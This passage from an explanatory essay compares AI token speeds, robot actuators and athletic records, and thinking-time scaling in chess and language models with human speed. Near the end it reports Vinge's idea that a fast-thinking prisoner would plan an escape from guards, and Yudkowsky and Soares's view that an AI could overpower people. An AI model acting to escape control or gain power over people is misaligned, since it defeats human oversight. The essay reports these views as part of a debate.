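where L is the number of layers, C is the chip's arithmetic speed, and R is the number of operations the chip can do in the time it takes to read one byte. Doubling the memory bandwidth halves R, so a pass takes an eighth as long, provided that the operator spreads the work over enough chips and that data can also travel between them twice as fast.

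Once the memory is fast enough, however, other delays limit the speed. One Cerebras wafer can read 21 petabytes a second, over 6,000 times as much as an H100. If Kimi K2.6 could use all of that bandwidth, it would read the 16 gigabytes of weights for a token in less than a microsecond. It actually generates 981 tokens a second, or about one per millisecond.

The Groq rack reduces the delays between chips. It spreads a model over 256 chips, which together hold 128 gigabytes of on-chip memory. Chips that share a calculation normally have to check that the data are ready and that the link is free. On the Groq rack, software plans every transfer in advance, down to the clock cycle, so the chips can skip these checks. Each chip also sends every small piece of a result as soon as that piece is ready. Longer input, as in a long conversation, did not slow Gemma 4, which ran at 3,382 tokens a second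 with 10,000 tokens of input and slightly faster with 100,000.

Language models could in principle run much faster on GPUs than they usually do. Eight B200 GPUs can together read 64 terabytes a second, and GLM-5.1 needs to read about 42 gigabytes per token when each weight takes one byte. If memory bandwidth were the only limit, the model could therefore produce about 1,500 tokens a second, but the best conventional software reached only 136 at that precision. Conventional software runs thousands of small programs one after another, each with its own start-up delay. TileRT, which Shan and colleagues tested, starts a single program that keeps running. This raised the speed to 494 tokens a second, but TileRT can serve only one request at a time.

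On GPUs, too, higher speed reduces total output. In another of their measurements, raising the speed for each user about tenfold, from 25 to 260 tokens a second, cut each GPU's total output about thirtyfold, from 5,900 tokens a second to 200. By Steinhardt's rule, output should have fallen only about threefold. The larger drop fits Erdil's later finding that delays between chips become important very early.

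Taalas's hardwired chip doesn't have to read its weights, but the company has to make a new chip for each model. Its first chip stores each weight in 3 or 6 bits.

Speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and a large model checks them, raises the speed further. Checking adds little time because a large model can process several tokens at once in almost the same time as one, as the AI researcher Karpathy explains. The gain depends on how predictable the text is. If the small model guesses eight tokens ahead and each guess has a 90% chance of acceptance, one pass of the large model yields 6.1 tokens on average, including one that the large model supplies itself. At a 50% chance, a pass yields only 2. Routine computer code can therefore appear much faster than surprising prose.

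Speculative decoding complicates any comparison with thought, because one serial step can produce several tokens. Cerebras uses it for Kimi K2.6. If each pass of the large model yields three tokens on average, 981 tokens a second requires only about 330 serial passes a second.

Diffusion models start with a row of blanks and fill in many positions on each pass, instead of writing from left to right, so they can need far fewer passes than there are tokens. In June 2026 Willison asked Google's DiffusionGemma for a drawing in code, and it returned 2,409 tokens in 4.4 seconds, or about 550 a second.

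### From tokens to speech and thought

In words, 750 tokens a second is about 560 a second. People speak at around 150 words a minute, or 2.5 a second:

560 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 225

By this measure, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast writes 225 times faster than a person talks. The ratio is about 290 for Kimi K2.6, 1,000 for Gemma 4 in the independent test, and 5,100 for Llama 3.1 8B on the Taalas chip.

Measuring in bits gives a similar answer. English text is predictable enough that each letter carries roughly one bit, or about 4 bits a token. Ordinary speech then carries about 13 bits a second, close to the 10 that Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate for human behaviour in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. At 750 tokens a second, the model's text carries about 3,000 bits a second, or 300 times Zheng and Meister's estimate. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, cites a maximum of 60 bits a second for talking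 or reading, which would reduce the ratio to 50.

Both measures count only output. Lawrence puts the ratio of computation to capacity for communication at about 10 for a desktop computer and 10¹⁶ for a person. The human figure depends on a very rough guess at the brain's computing power, but it is hard to dispute that people compute far more than they can communicate. A chess player may study the board for ten minutes without speaking, and measuring in words per second would put their speed of thought at zero.

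A reasoning model also writes tokens to itself before it answers, often many more than the user sees. In one Artificial Analysis test, Kimi K2.6 received 10,000 tokens of input and took 5.6 seconds to return a 500-token answer. It wrote the answer at 981 tokens a second, which took only half a second, and spent most of the remaining time reading the input and reasoning. Over the whole 5.6 seconds, it produced 67 words of answer a second, which is 27 times the speed of speech, compared with 290 times while it was writing the answer.

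That lower figure slightly understates the machine's speed advantage, because people also need time to read and think before they answer. Just reading 10,000 tokens at four words a second would take a person about half an hour. A fair comparison would count the total time each takes to read, think and answer.

In 2023, Steinhardt extrapolated past trends in *What will GPT-2030 look like* to imagine GPT2030, a typical large model of 2030. According to *How much is 1.8 million years of work*, he forecast that it would think and work five times as fast as a person and that at least a million copies could run in parallel. A million copies would together do five million years of human work in a year, mostly because of their number.

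A fivefold speedup over human speech is only about 17 tokens a second, and the standard version of GPT-5.6 Sol is already three times faster than that. This doesn't show that the forecast came true early, because a model can write quickly and still need several attempts at a job, or fail to finish it.

### Time to finish a whole task

Whole tasks speed up less than token rates do. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, reports tests by Cerebras, which sells the hardware. On GDP-Val, a set of tasks from professional work such as legal briefs and financial models, the Ultrafast version finished 5.6 times sooner than the standard one, with no loss of quality. If it wrote tokens 14 times faster throughout, Amdahl's law gives the share p of the original time that went into writing them:

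1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/14) = 5.6, so p ≈ 0.88

The other 12% would then be spent on things that faster writing can't speed up, such as loading files or running programs. Even instant writing would make these tasks less than nine times faster. The true share may differ, because OpenAI claims 14 only as a maximum.

Cerebras also ran Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast took 11 hours and 11 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes with comparable accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast finished the exam seven times as fast, although according to Er it writes 11 times as fast. Part of the difference between these ratios may come from one model writing more tokens per question.

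Tasks that depend on slow tools speed up even less. Nvidia says that 5,000 tokens of reasoning and code take 50 seconds at 100 tokens a second, but only about 1.5 seconds on the Groq rack. If the program's tests then run for a minute, the whole cycle shrinks from 110 seconds to 61.5, which is less than twice as fast. OpenAI's researchers face similar waits when they use Ultrafast to plan and review experiments.

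All these tests compare one AI system with another, so none of them measures the speedup factor over people. To measure it, researchers would give skilled people and a machine the same tasks, information and tools, and time each from receiving a task to producing an acceptable result. Judges would mark the results without knowing which came from the machine, and the researchers would compare times only for work of equal quality.

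A measure of speedup would have to include failed attempts and the time spent checking. Suppose a person needs two hours for a job and a machine needs five minutes per attempt, which is 24 times faster. If the machine succeeds only half the time, and someone spends ten minutes checking each attempt, an acceptable result takes 30 minutes on average, and the speedup drops to 4. Running the same model at both standard and Ultrafast speed would also help show how much of the machine's time goes to writing tokens and how much to waiting.

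## How fast robots sense and move

Some language models write hundreds of times faster than people talk, but no robot can walk or lift hundreds of times faster than a person. A robot has to move parts that have mass, and the force and power needed rise steeply with speed. Robots do react much faster than people, and since 2026 a few humanoid robots have also run faster than any human.

### Muscle compared with machines

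A muscle pulls when protein filaments inside its fibres slide past one another. A nerve signal first has to release calcium in each fibre, so the force takes tens of milliseconds to build. In an electric motor, current through coils creates a magnetic field that turns the rotor, and the current can build up in a few milliseconds or less. A hydraulic cylinder takes about ten milliseconds, mostly because a valve has to open. A piezoelectric actuator, made of a ceramic that changes length under a voltage, responds in well under a millisecond but stretches by only about a thousandth of its length.

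| Actuator | Time to respond | Power per kilogram | Force per square centimetre | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human muscle | Tens of ms | 50 W sustained, 100–400 W peak | 10–35 N | About 40% |
| Electric motor | A few ms | 170–500 W | Depends on the gears | Up to about 90% before gear losses |
| Hydraulic cylinder | About 10 ms | Very high, without the pump | About 2,000 N | Often low, because valves waste pressure |
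| Piezoelectric stack | Under 1 ms | Depends on the frequency | About 3,000 N | High, but only over a tiny movement |
| HASEL artificial muscle | A few ms | 360 W | 30 N | Up to 21% |

*Do robots outperform humans in human-centered domains?* (Riener, Rabezzana and Zimmermann, 2023) gives the muscle figures, and *The biohybrid autonomous robots (BAR)* gives the power of electric motors. *HASEL Artificial Muscles for a New Generation of Lifelike Robots* describes the last type, which uses high voltage to squeeze liquid inside soft pouches. The other values are typical engineering figures, though *Review of Quadruped Robots for Dynamic Locomotion* (Liao, 2020) and *Soft Skins With Reversible Thickness Morphing* support the general assessments of hydraulics and piezoelectric stacks.

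Muscle does fairly well in every column except response time, though it comes first in none, and it repairs itself. A muscle can contract about a billion times in a lifetime, while the best HASEL actuators have lasted about a million cycles. At one contraction a second, a billion contractions would take 32 years and a million would take 12 days.

Power figures also make the machines look better than they are. *Characterization and Thermal Management of a DC Motor-Driven Resonant Actuator* (2020) compares small robots with flying and running animals and finds that the robots' actuators had on average 340% more power per kilogram. It calls this result misleading because the calculation counts only the motor's mass, while a muscle also stores energy and does the work of some of the electronics. The advantage is smaller for whole actuators. *Compliant actuators that mimic biological muscle performance*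 (2023) gives 94 to 112 watts per kilogram for complete units with a motor and a spring, which is about twice what muscle can sustain but near the bottom of muscle's peak range.

Motors may also make up little of a robot's weight, so a robot with better actuators than a person's muscles can still have a weaker body. *The Penn Jerboa* (2015) reports that motors account for only 8% of the mass of the six-legged robot X-RHex. If those motors produced 500 watts per kilogram, the robot would have 40 watts per kilogram of body. A person is about 40% muscle, which would give 40 to 160 watts per kilogram of body if every muscle worked at peak power at once, though this never happens.

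### Gears, heat and impact

Electric motors run best at high speed and low torque (turning force), while a leg needs high torque at low speed. Engineers therefore put gears between them. A gear ratio of N multiplies the torque by N and divides the speed by N. It also multiplies the rotor's inertia, its resistance to a change in speed, by N², because the rotor has to turn N times as fast as the joint and pushes back on it through the same gears. With a motor torque τ and inertias J for the limb and the rotor, the joint's acceleration is

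N × τ ÷ (J of limb + N² × J of rotor)

Suppose a motor with a torque of 2 newton-metres and a top speed of 3,000 revolutions a minute drives a human-sized knee. The lower leg and foot have a moment of inertia of about 0.4 kg·m², and the motor's rotor has one of 0.0001 kg·m².

| Gear ratio | Torque at the knee | Top speed of the knee | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 N·m | 1,800° a second | 49 rad/s² |
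| 50 | 100 N·m | 360° a second | 154 rad/s² |
| 200 | 400 N·m | 90° a second | 91 rad/s² |

A sprinter's knee turns at more than 1,000° a second, which is too fast for the middle gear. The lowest gear accelerates only a third as fast as the middle one. The highest gear has a lower top speed than the middle one and also accelerates more slowly, because the motor uses most of its torque to spin up its own rotor. A bigger motor would help, but putting it in the leg would make the leg heavier.

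High gear ratios also make a robot's joints vulnerable to impact. When a foot hits the ground, the joint has to give way, but a rotor behind a high gear ratio strongly resists being turned, so the gear teeth take the shock. The Penn Jerboa, a small two-legged robot with a tail, avoids this by driving its legs without gears.

Heat limits how long a motor can exert its full torque. Torque is roughly proportional to current, but the heat in the coils is proportional to the square of the current, so doubling the torque produces four times the heat. The electronics that supply the current also heat up. In the Jerboa, they overheat before the motors do, which keeps the steady current to about 10 amperes and the torque to about 1 newton-metre.

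### What inertia allows

Better motors and cooling would still leave the limb's own inertia. A straight human arm has an inertia of about 0.5 kg·m² about the shoulder. Suppose it swings through a quarter turn in a time t, speeding up for the first half and braking for the second. The torque must then be

torque = 4 × inertia × angle ÷ t²

Halving the time requires four times the torque and eight times the peak power. For an arm 0.7 metres long, the figures are:

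| Time for the swing | Torque | Peak power | Top speed of the hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 79 N·m | 1.2 kW | 11 m/s |
| 0.1 s | 310 N·m | 10 kW | 22 m/s |
| 0.02 s | 7,900 N·m | 1.2 MW | 110 m/s |

The first row shows a brisk human swing. A swing ten times faster would need as much power as a small train. At 1,000 times human speed, the hand would move at 11 kilometres a second, roughly the speed a spacecraft needs to escape the Earth's gravity.

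The arm would break long before that. Each part of a swinging arm has to hold everything beyond it, so a uniform arm tears apart at the shoulder when the speed of its tip exceeds √(2 × strength ÷ density). For a strong aluminium alloy, this limit is about 600 metres a second whatever the arm's length, which is 55 times the speed of the hand in the 0.2-second swing. A real arm with joints, motors and something in its hand would fail at a much lower speed. A fast mind can avoid these forces only with a smaller body, as in Hanson's proposal for millimetre-high ems.

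### Table tennis at 20 milliseconds

Table tennis tests reactions and movement together. A ball at 20 metres a second crosses the table in about 0.14 seconds, and its spin changes its path in the air and at the bounce. Ace, built by Sony AI, is the first robot to compete with elite players under official rules. Engineers have built table tennis robots since 1983, but earlier ones mostly played amateurs, often with modified equipment. *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players with an Autonomous Robot*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, describes Ace's results.

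Sony AI's robot uses nine cameras to locate the ball 200 times a second to within millimetres. Three event-based sensors, which register only the pixels where the brightness changes, measure the ball's spin up to 700 times a second. Sony AI's *Ace Research Project* reports that this sensing takes 10.2 milliseconds. A neural network then commands an arm with two sliding joints and six rotating ones, and can correct the swing 1,000 times a second. According to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026), the robot's end-to-end latency is 20.2 milliseconds, while that of elite players is about 230 milliseconds, or about 11 times as long.

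The network learned its strokes by trial and error in a simulation, where a second network, the critic, judged each choice. The critic had exact information about the simulated ball, while the network that controlled the arm received only imperfect data like that from real sensors. The strokes then worked on the real robot without further training, although the simulation had errors. For example, it overestimated the air resistance on very fast balls, which the team discovered only when people began to hit harder smashes at Ace.

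In April 2025 Ace won three of five matches against elite players, who had each played for over ten years and trained about 20 hours a week. It lost both matches against professionals but won one game. Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026) notes that Ace won points by varying its spin rather than simply by hitting faster shots. Ace first beat a professional in December 2025. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that between February and April 2026 it played eight current or recent professionals and beat seven of them at least once.

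One of the seven was Miu Hirano, once ranked fifth in the world, who thought Ace might rank in the top ten among women but only about fiftieth among men. Ace's results were also better against women. It won all its matches against three of the four women and 75% in one of its sessions with the fourth. Against the four men, its win rates were 100%, 50%, 33% and zero. Five of the nine sessions were internal tests without outside umpires, but Ace also won matches against all four professionals it faced with umpires present.

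### Reacting sooner and moving faster

Ace gains mostly from reacting sooner. Suppose a ball reaches the player 400 milliseconds after the opponent hits it. A person who takes 230 milliseconds to react has 170 left to move, while Ace, which takes 20, has 380, or 2.2 times as long. If a player starts from rest and has to stop again before hitting the ball, the distance covered is proportional to the acceleration times the square of the time. With the same acceleration, Ace could cover five times the distance, and a person would have to accelerate five times as hard to match it.

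Hirano's account fits this calculation. Wherever she hit the ball, Ace seemed to be there already, and the robot stopped before it struck, which made its shots hard to predict. Sony AI describes the arm's acceleration as human-level. Ace's shots against the professionals were about as fast as theirs, but with less spin than their best.

But good players read the opponent's stance and swing and start to move before the ball leaves the racket, so the calculation exaggerates Ace's advantage on ordinary shots. It is more accurate when the ball clips the net, since nobody can foresee that. A ball at 20 metres a second travels 4.6 metres, well over the length of the table, in the 230 milliseconds a person takes to react, but only 40 centimetres in Ace's 20.2 milliseconds.

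Ace already had its 20.2-millisecond latency when it lost both professional matches in 2025, so quick reactions alone were not enough to make it play like a professional. Afterwards the engineers shortened the detection of the ball by only about 1.5 milliseconds. They also removed more than 4 kilograms from the robot, fitted stronger motors at two joints, trained it on shots by better players, and doubled the size of the network that controls the arm. The larger network still had only 4.5 million weights, less than a thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 8B, which helps explain how it can issue a new command every millisecond.

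Drone racing separates reaction from movement more clearly, because the human and the computer can fly equally powerful drones. In 2023, researchers at the University of Zurich reported in *Nature* that their system, Swift, had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Swift's latency was about 40 milliseconds, while the pilots' was about 220, more than five times as long. Yet Swift's fastest race took about 17.5 seconds, only half a second (about 3%) less than the best human race. Most of a race is spent flying, which the drone's motors limit equally for both, and a pilot can also plan a turn before reaching it.

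Collisions, rather than lack of speed, caused most of Swift's ten defeats. In April 2025 an autonomous drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former league champions in a knockout contest in Abu Dhabi. It had a single forward-facing camera and a top speed of 96 kilometres an hour.

### Running records

Two years before robots broke human running records, roboticists were still trying to explain why robots ran so badly. *Why can animals outrun robots?* (Burden, 2024) describes a review that compared animals and machines in power supply, frame, actuators, sensors and control. The review found that engineered parts mostly matched or outperformed biological ones, and concluded that animals' advantage must come from how their parts work together. *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (2026) also finds that four-legged robots have actuators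 with more power per kilogram and more torque than muscle, but that the robots are not proportionally faster.

Two-legged robots became much faster runners between 2025 and 2026. Beijing's first half-marathon for humanoid robots, in 2025, had a winning time of 2 hours 40 minutes. In April 2026 a robot called Lightning, from the phone maker Honor, won in 50 minutes 26 seconds without remote control. The Straits Times' *China's humanoid robot race showcases robotics strides* (2026) gives the human record as 57 minutes 20 seconds. A remote-controlled Lightning finished in 48 minutes 19 seconds, despite crashing into a barricade near the end and needing help to get up, but the organisers multiplied its time by 1.2 to encourage robots that steer themselves.

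Part of this came from better cooling. Teams combined liquid and air cooling to lower joint temperatures from 70–80°C to about 60°C, according to People's Daily Online's *China-developed humanoid robot breaks half-marathon record in Beijing* (2026). The rules also let teams change batteries during the race, which some did in under ten seconds. People still have a large advantage in stored energy. Burden estimates that a runner powered by metabolism could go nearly a hundred times further than one powered by batteries if neither could stop to refuel.

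Humanoid robots beat the men's 100-metre world record in August 2026, at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. Tiangong Ultra, a robot that the company X-Humanoid designed for athletics, ran 9.39 seconds on 22 August, compared with Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. Xinhua's *Humanoid robots beat men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026) reports that another robot ran 9.32 seconds two hours later. Tiangong Ultra then ran 8.86 seconds on 25 August and 8.64 in the final the next day.

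The winning time a year earlier was an adjusted 21.50 seconds. People's Daily Online's *初の人型ロボット「100メートル走優勝者」誕生* (2025) explains that the organisers multiplied the times of self-steering robots by 0.8, so the winner, an earlier Tiangong Ultra, must have taken nearly 27 seconds, and a rival crossed the line before it. Tiangong Ultra's unadjusted time therefore fell to about a third in one year.

| Distance | Robot, 2026 | Human mark | Robot's average speed ÷ human's |
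|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 8.64 s | 9.58 s (Bolt, 2009) | 1.11 |
| 400 m | 38.15 s | 43.03 s (van Niekerk, 2016) | 1.13 |
| 1,500 m | 2 min 21.64 s | 3 min 26.00 s (El Guerrouj, 1998) | 1.45 |
| Half-marathon | 50 min 26 s | 57 min 20 s (Kiplimo, 2026) | 1.14 |

Despite its quick motors, Tiangong Ultra waited almost a second before starting its first record run, apparently because it failed to register the starting signal. Bolt had reacted in 0.146 seconds. AsiaOne's *China's record robotic strides show the limits of human speed* (2026) cites an estimate that Bolt would have reached the five-metre mark almost two seconds ahead. The robot didn't tire, and it made up the time with shorter, faster steps, taking more than 50 to Bolt's 41.

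The robot's top speed exceeds 17 metres a second, about 1.4 times Usain Bolt's top speed of a little over 12. Jack Guo, who leads the robot's development, says in The Straits Times' *After outrunning Usain Bolt, China’s robot champion races towards real-world work* that its heavy legs limited its early acceleration, and that legs and waists broke during development.

The robot could not stop safely either. It ran into a padded wall beyond the finish line, and after the 8.86-second run it fell over and a small fire broke out in its torso. Better control would solve only part of this problem, because even if the feet can brake with a force equal to the robot's weight, stopping from 17 metres a second takes at least 15 metres.

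Several roboticists warned against reading too much into the records. In The Business Times' *Chinese robots have beaten Usain Bolt’s 100 m record*, Michael Milford of Queensland University of Technology calls the robots "capable in very specific and somewhat contrived events". Alan Fern of Oregon State University helped set the 2022 record for a two-legged robot, at 24.73 seconds. He considers the improvement since then an enormous achievement, but attributes it to better hardware and refined control rather than a breakthrough. He was more impressed by a robot that played tennis against a person at the same games, because it had to respond to something unpredictable. In CNA's *Chinese humanoid robot sets new 100m sprint record at Beijing Games*, Dennis Hong of the University of California, Los Angeles, says the harder questions are whether robots can stop safely, recognise unexpected obstacles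 and recover from mistakes.

### Boxes, cups and laundry

Robots have been faster than people at some kinds of handling for decades. Machines that assemble circuit boards place tens of thousands of components an hour. A person with tweezers who placed one every ten seconds would place 360 an hour, so the machine is about a hundred times faster. The components weigh almost nothing, arrive in a known position, and are all alike.

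Robots lose this speed advantage when lifting boxes in a factory, which is closer to ordinary human work. X-Humanoid has tested a robot that lifts 8-to-12-kilogram boxes onto shelves at an engine factory in Beijing, and the factory describes the trial as an early-stage exploration. UBTech, one of X-Humanoid's investors, told the *Financial Times* early in 2026 that its humanoids were only 30% to 50% as productive as people, and only in certain tasks such as stacking boxes and checking quality. This is a manufacturer's estimate for favourable tasks, so the average for factory work is probably lower.

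Housework is harder still, because the objects vary and many bend, spill or break. A person holding a wet glass uses some of the roughly 17,000 touch receptors in each hand to feel it begin to slip, then tightens their grip. Riener and colleagues found in 2023 that robots' cameras, touch sensors and motors were mostly better than the human equivalents, but robots still couldn't match human dexterity in complex manipulation. Their survey is too old to show what robots can do now, but CNA reported that in August 2026 the *People's Daily* still described housekeeping and care robots as being in the pilot phase. Fern says that, outside entertainment and a few tightly constrained industrial settings, humanoids aren't yet reliable enough for messy surroundings.

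Small failure rates matter a great deal in such work. Suppose clearing a table takes 20 separate grasps. A robot that succeeds at 95% of grasps clears the table without a mistake only 36% of the time, and one that succeeds at 99% does so 82% of the time. If a robot spends 3 seconds on each object but needs a minute of someone's help after one failure in every 50 attempts, it averages 4.2 seconds per object. Moving its arm twice as fast would reduce that only to 2.7 seconds, and might cause more failures.

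More computing power alone might not solve this. Burden argues that even a robot with perfect information about its body and surroundings would not run as well as an animal, because engineers don't yet know how to use that information. He gives the example of a parasitic wasp that destroys more than 7,000 of its roughly 7,400 neurons as it matures, then flies and finds its hosts with fewer than 400.

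### How much a quick reaction saves

Robots' largest physical speed advantage over people is in reaction time, where Ace is 11 times as fast. But reacting is only part of a task, so the whole task speeds up by less (Amdahl's law). If a person takes 230 milliseconds to react and 170 to move, a robot with Ace's latency and a human-speed arm finishes in 190 milliseconds instead of 400, about twice as fast. Putting a box on a shelf might take a person 10 seconds and involve three such reactions. Ace's latency would save about 0.6 seconds, making the job only 7% faster.

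The running results, in which the best robots reach 1.1 to 1.45 times human speed, are a better guide for work that consists mainly of moving a human-sized body. Robots that handle varied objects lack even that advantage. A factory robot working at half human speed could do as much in 20 hours a day as a person does in 10, but it would take twice as long to get each box to the shelf.

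## Whether more thinking time gives greater ability

A fast mind has its largest advantage in mental work, where it doesn't have to wait for limbs to move. If people can already do the work, the fast mind finishes sooner. Extra thinking time would matter more if it also let the mind solve problems that people can't solve at all. Chess programs and AI models now provide a good deal of evidence about when more time has this effect.

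### Speed, quality and reach

Besides speed and collective superintelligence, Bostrom describes a third form, quality superintelligence. Such a mind can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, but it need not be faster than people at the work they can do. *Superintelligence 5* explains the idea by analogy with the gap between people and other animals.

Each form is best at different tasks, which Bostrom calls its direct reach. A large group does well on work that divides into parts, and a fast mind does well on work with many steps that must be done in order. But he thinks all three have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually produce the others. For example, a fast mind could spend a thousand years of its own time designing a cleverer mind, then hand over the problem it couldn't solve.

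In principle, speed might be enough even without that step, but the work would be very slow. A person with a pencil, enough paper and a list of rules can carry out any calculation that a computer can, so if a cleverer mind is a kind of computation, a person could work through its thoughts by hand. Erdil estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At one operation per second, a person would need 32 million years to reproduce one second of that work, and a mind a million times faster would still need 32 years. Bostrom's claim is therefore plausible only if the fast mind can build better machines, which may require experiments and factories that run at their usual pace.

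Bostrom writes on the website Edge that better mental architecture and better ways of learning may matter even more than processing power, though they are harder to predict.

### A dog's mind at high speed

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the computer scientist and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge doubted that speed alone would make a mind profoundly different from ours. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He called a human-level mind that merely runs fast "weak superhumanity" and something beyond that "strong superhumanity".

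Chess provides a small-scale example of the fast dog. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, has weaker settings designed to make it choose inferior moves. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) reports 1,000 games in which both players used the weakest setting, but one had a tenth of a second per move and the other had up to 10 seconds. Extra time matters a great deal at strong settings, but here up to 100 times as much hardly affected the results, because the program discarded better moves that it found.

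The usual reply to Vinge is that human-level minds can build on their earlier thoughts, while a dog mostly can't. A person can write down a result, check it the next day, study a new subject and make tools. Vinge thought that someone with a PhD and a good computer could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test of 1993. History also supports the reply, since human brains have changed little in ten thousand years while human knowledge has grown enormously. But that growth took billions of people with different ideas who could test them against the world, so it doesn't prove that one fast mind could do the same alone.

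Vinge argued that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the guards would find a way to escape, because the prisoner could plan for a year in about half a minute of the guards' time. But he suspected that a mind of fixed capacity would, after a few thousand years, resemble a repeating tape loop. At a million times human speed, it would reach that point within a day or two of ordinary time.

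Yudkowsky and Soares think such limits matter less. In If Anyone Builds It, they argue that an AI might gain a decisive advantage by being far ahead in only one or two respects, and compare it with the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were no better than those of the people they conquered. Historians also credit smallpox and local allies for the conquest, and the comparison concerns power rather than insight. A fast mind might well defeat people without being able to understand anything they can't.

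### Thinking time in chess

Chess allows precise measurements, because a program can play thousands of games against a copy that has less time. Players' strength is measured in Elo points. If one player is rated D points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

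*Newer and older results showing the average depth for games* (2023) reprints measurements from the Stockfish project. Running the program 1% faster adds 2.1 points when each side has about 10 seconds for the whole game, and 1.4 points when each has about a minute. Doubling the speed takes about 70 successive gains of 1%, so if each gain added the same number of points, doubling would add 146 points in the shorter games and 100 in the longer ones.

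Other programs show the same decline. In *Doubling of time control*, a discussion on the forum TalkChess, the first doubling of time adds 144 points and the second adds 133. One participant extrapolated the results for the program Komodo to a level where every game is a draw and more time adds nothing. Draws probably explain part of the decline, because no player can do better than perfect play.

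Until then, thinking time can make up for a lack of skill. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) tested a neural network that had almost stopped improving. Further training raised the program's rating by 16 points when it made 64 searches per move, and produced no lasting gain at 400. But going from 64 to 400 searches raised the rating from 2,331 to 2,710, or about 143 points per doubling. The figure is approximate because the program played different opponents at the two settings.

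The Stockfish project also compared extra time with extra processors. With 10 seconds each, eight processor threads beat a single thread by 327 points. When the single thread had 80 seconds and the eight threads still had 10, the eight threads lost by 66 points. Eight times the time was therefore worth about 393 points, and eight times the processors was worth about 83% as much. As Bostrom's argument implies, one fast player is better than a team with the same total computing power, but the difference is small.

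### One long chain of thought or many short ones

Language models gained a form of thinking time in September 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI reported that o1 became more accurate as it used more computation on each question. A user can apply that computation sequentially, by making one chain longer or having the model revise its answer, or in parallel, by having the model make many separate attempts and choosing among the results. The sequential method resembles a fast mind, and the parallel method a group of copies.

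If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k separate attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success, but if each has a 0.01% chance, reaching 90% takes about 23,000. Someone also has to recognise the right answer. A common method is to choose the most frequent answer, but this fails when a wrong answer is more common. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, more attempts make this method more likely to choose the wrong one.

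The simplest way to lengthen a single chain of reasoning is to stop the model from ending it. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a program blocks the marker that would end the reasoning and adds the word "Wait", which encourages the model to reconsider. Doing this a few times improved accuracy, but only up to a point.

Tests of whether one long chain of reasoning beats several separate attempts have given opposite results on different tasks. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) gave models 16,000 tokens per question. Dividing the tokens among separate chains gave about 22% higher accuracy than spending them on one chain that was repeatedly told to think more. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) had Google's Gemma 3 12B carry out a long series of simple steps, and found that step-by-step reasoning beat a vote among short answers that used the same number of tokens. One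 would expect this when a task consists of serial steps.

Long chains also tend to get stuck. In *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026) had three models improve their own answers over many rounds, using three methods. The tasks were 400 questions from mathematics olympiads, 39 harder mathematics questions and 100 questions about games such as chess. On average, 53.8% of the runs settled within four rounds into a set of answers they were unlikely to leave. Settling does no harm if the answer is right, but Rance and colleagues estimate that escaping wrong answers would raise accuracy by at least 5.8 percentage points.

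They then chose the model for each step at random from OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B and two weaker models. The table compares this mixture with GPT OSS 120B alone.

| Method | Olympiad questions: stuck within four rounds | Harder mathematics | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the last answer, then try again | 50% alone, 30% mixed | 39% alone, 11% mixed | 23% alone, 13% mixed |
| Criticise the last answer, then revise it | 57% alone, 33% mixed | 38% alone, 11% mixed | 27% alone, 19% mixed |
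| Combine several earlier answers | 89% alone, 68% mixed | 73% alone, 51% mixed | 81% alone, 50% mixed |

The mixed runs found a correct answer at some stage for 3.3 percentage points more of the problems than the same number of separate attempts did, but they also abandoned correct answers more often. Final accuracy rose only with a schedule that balanced the mixture against the strongest model alone, and the gain was a little over 2 points. Rance and colleagues didn't test the leading models of 2026, which may get stuck less often. Their results still support the exception in *Superintelligence 5*, that variety can give a group an advantage over a single fast mind, since adding a weaker model with different habits can sometimes help more than giving one model extra time.

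### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Longer reasoning can make models less accurate on some tasks. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found this effect on tasks the researchers had chosen, using two kinds of test. In one, they gave Claude and several open models reasoning limits from zero to several thousand tokens, and set OpenAI's reasoning models to low, medium or high effort. In the other, they asked each question five times and compared the longer responses with the shorter ones. The first kind gives better evidence because it controls length directly, whereas a model left to set its own length may write more when it is already getting a question wrong.

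More thinking time often does little for questions that depend on knowledge. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that some reasoning could be better than none, but that adding more eventually stopped helping or made results worse. Someone who never learned the date of a minor battle won't work it out by thinking for an hour, and may convince themselves of a wrong answer. A library or a search engine would help them more than thinking faster.

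*Benchmark Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports that AI agents, which use tools to carry out longer tasks, eventually became unstable because the record of their earlier actions grew long. Making separate attempts avoided this and raised the chance that at least one would succeed, but the agents often failed to pick the successful one.

### Agents and people over hours and days

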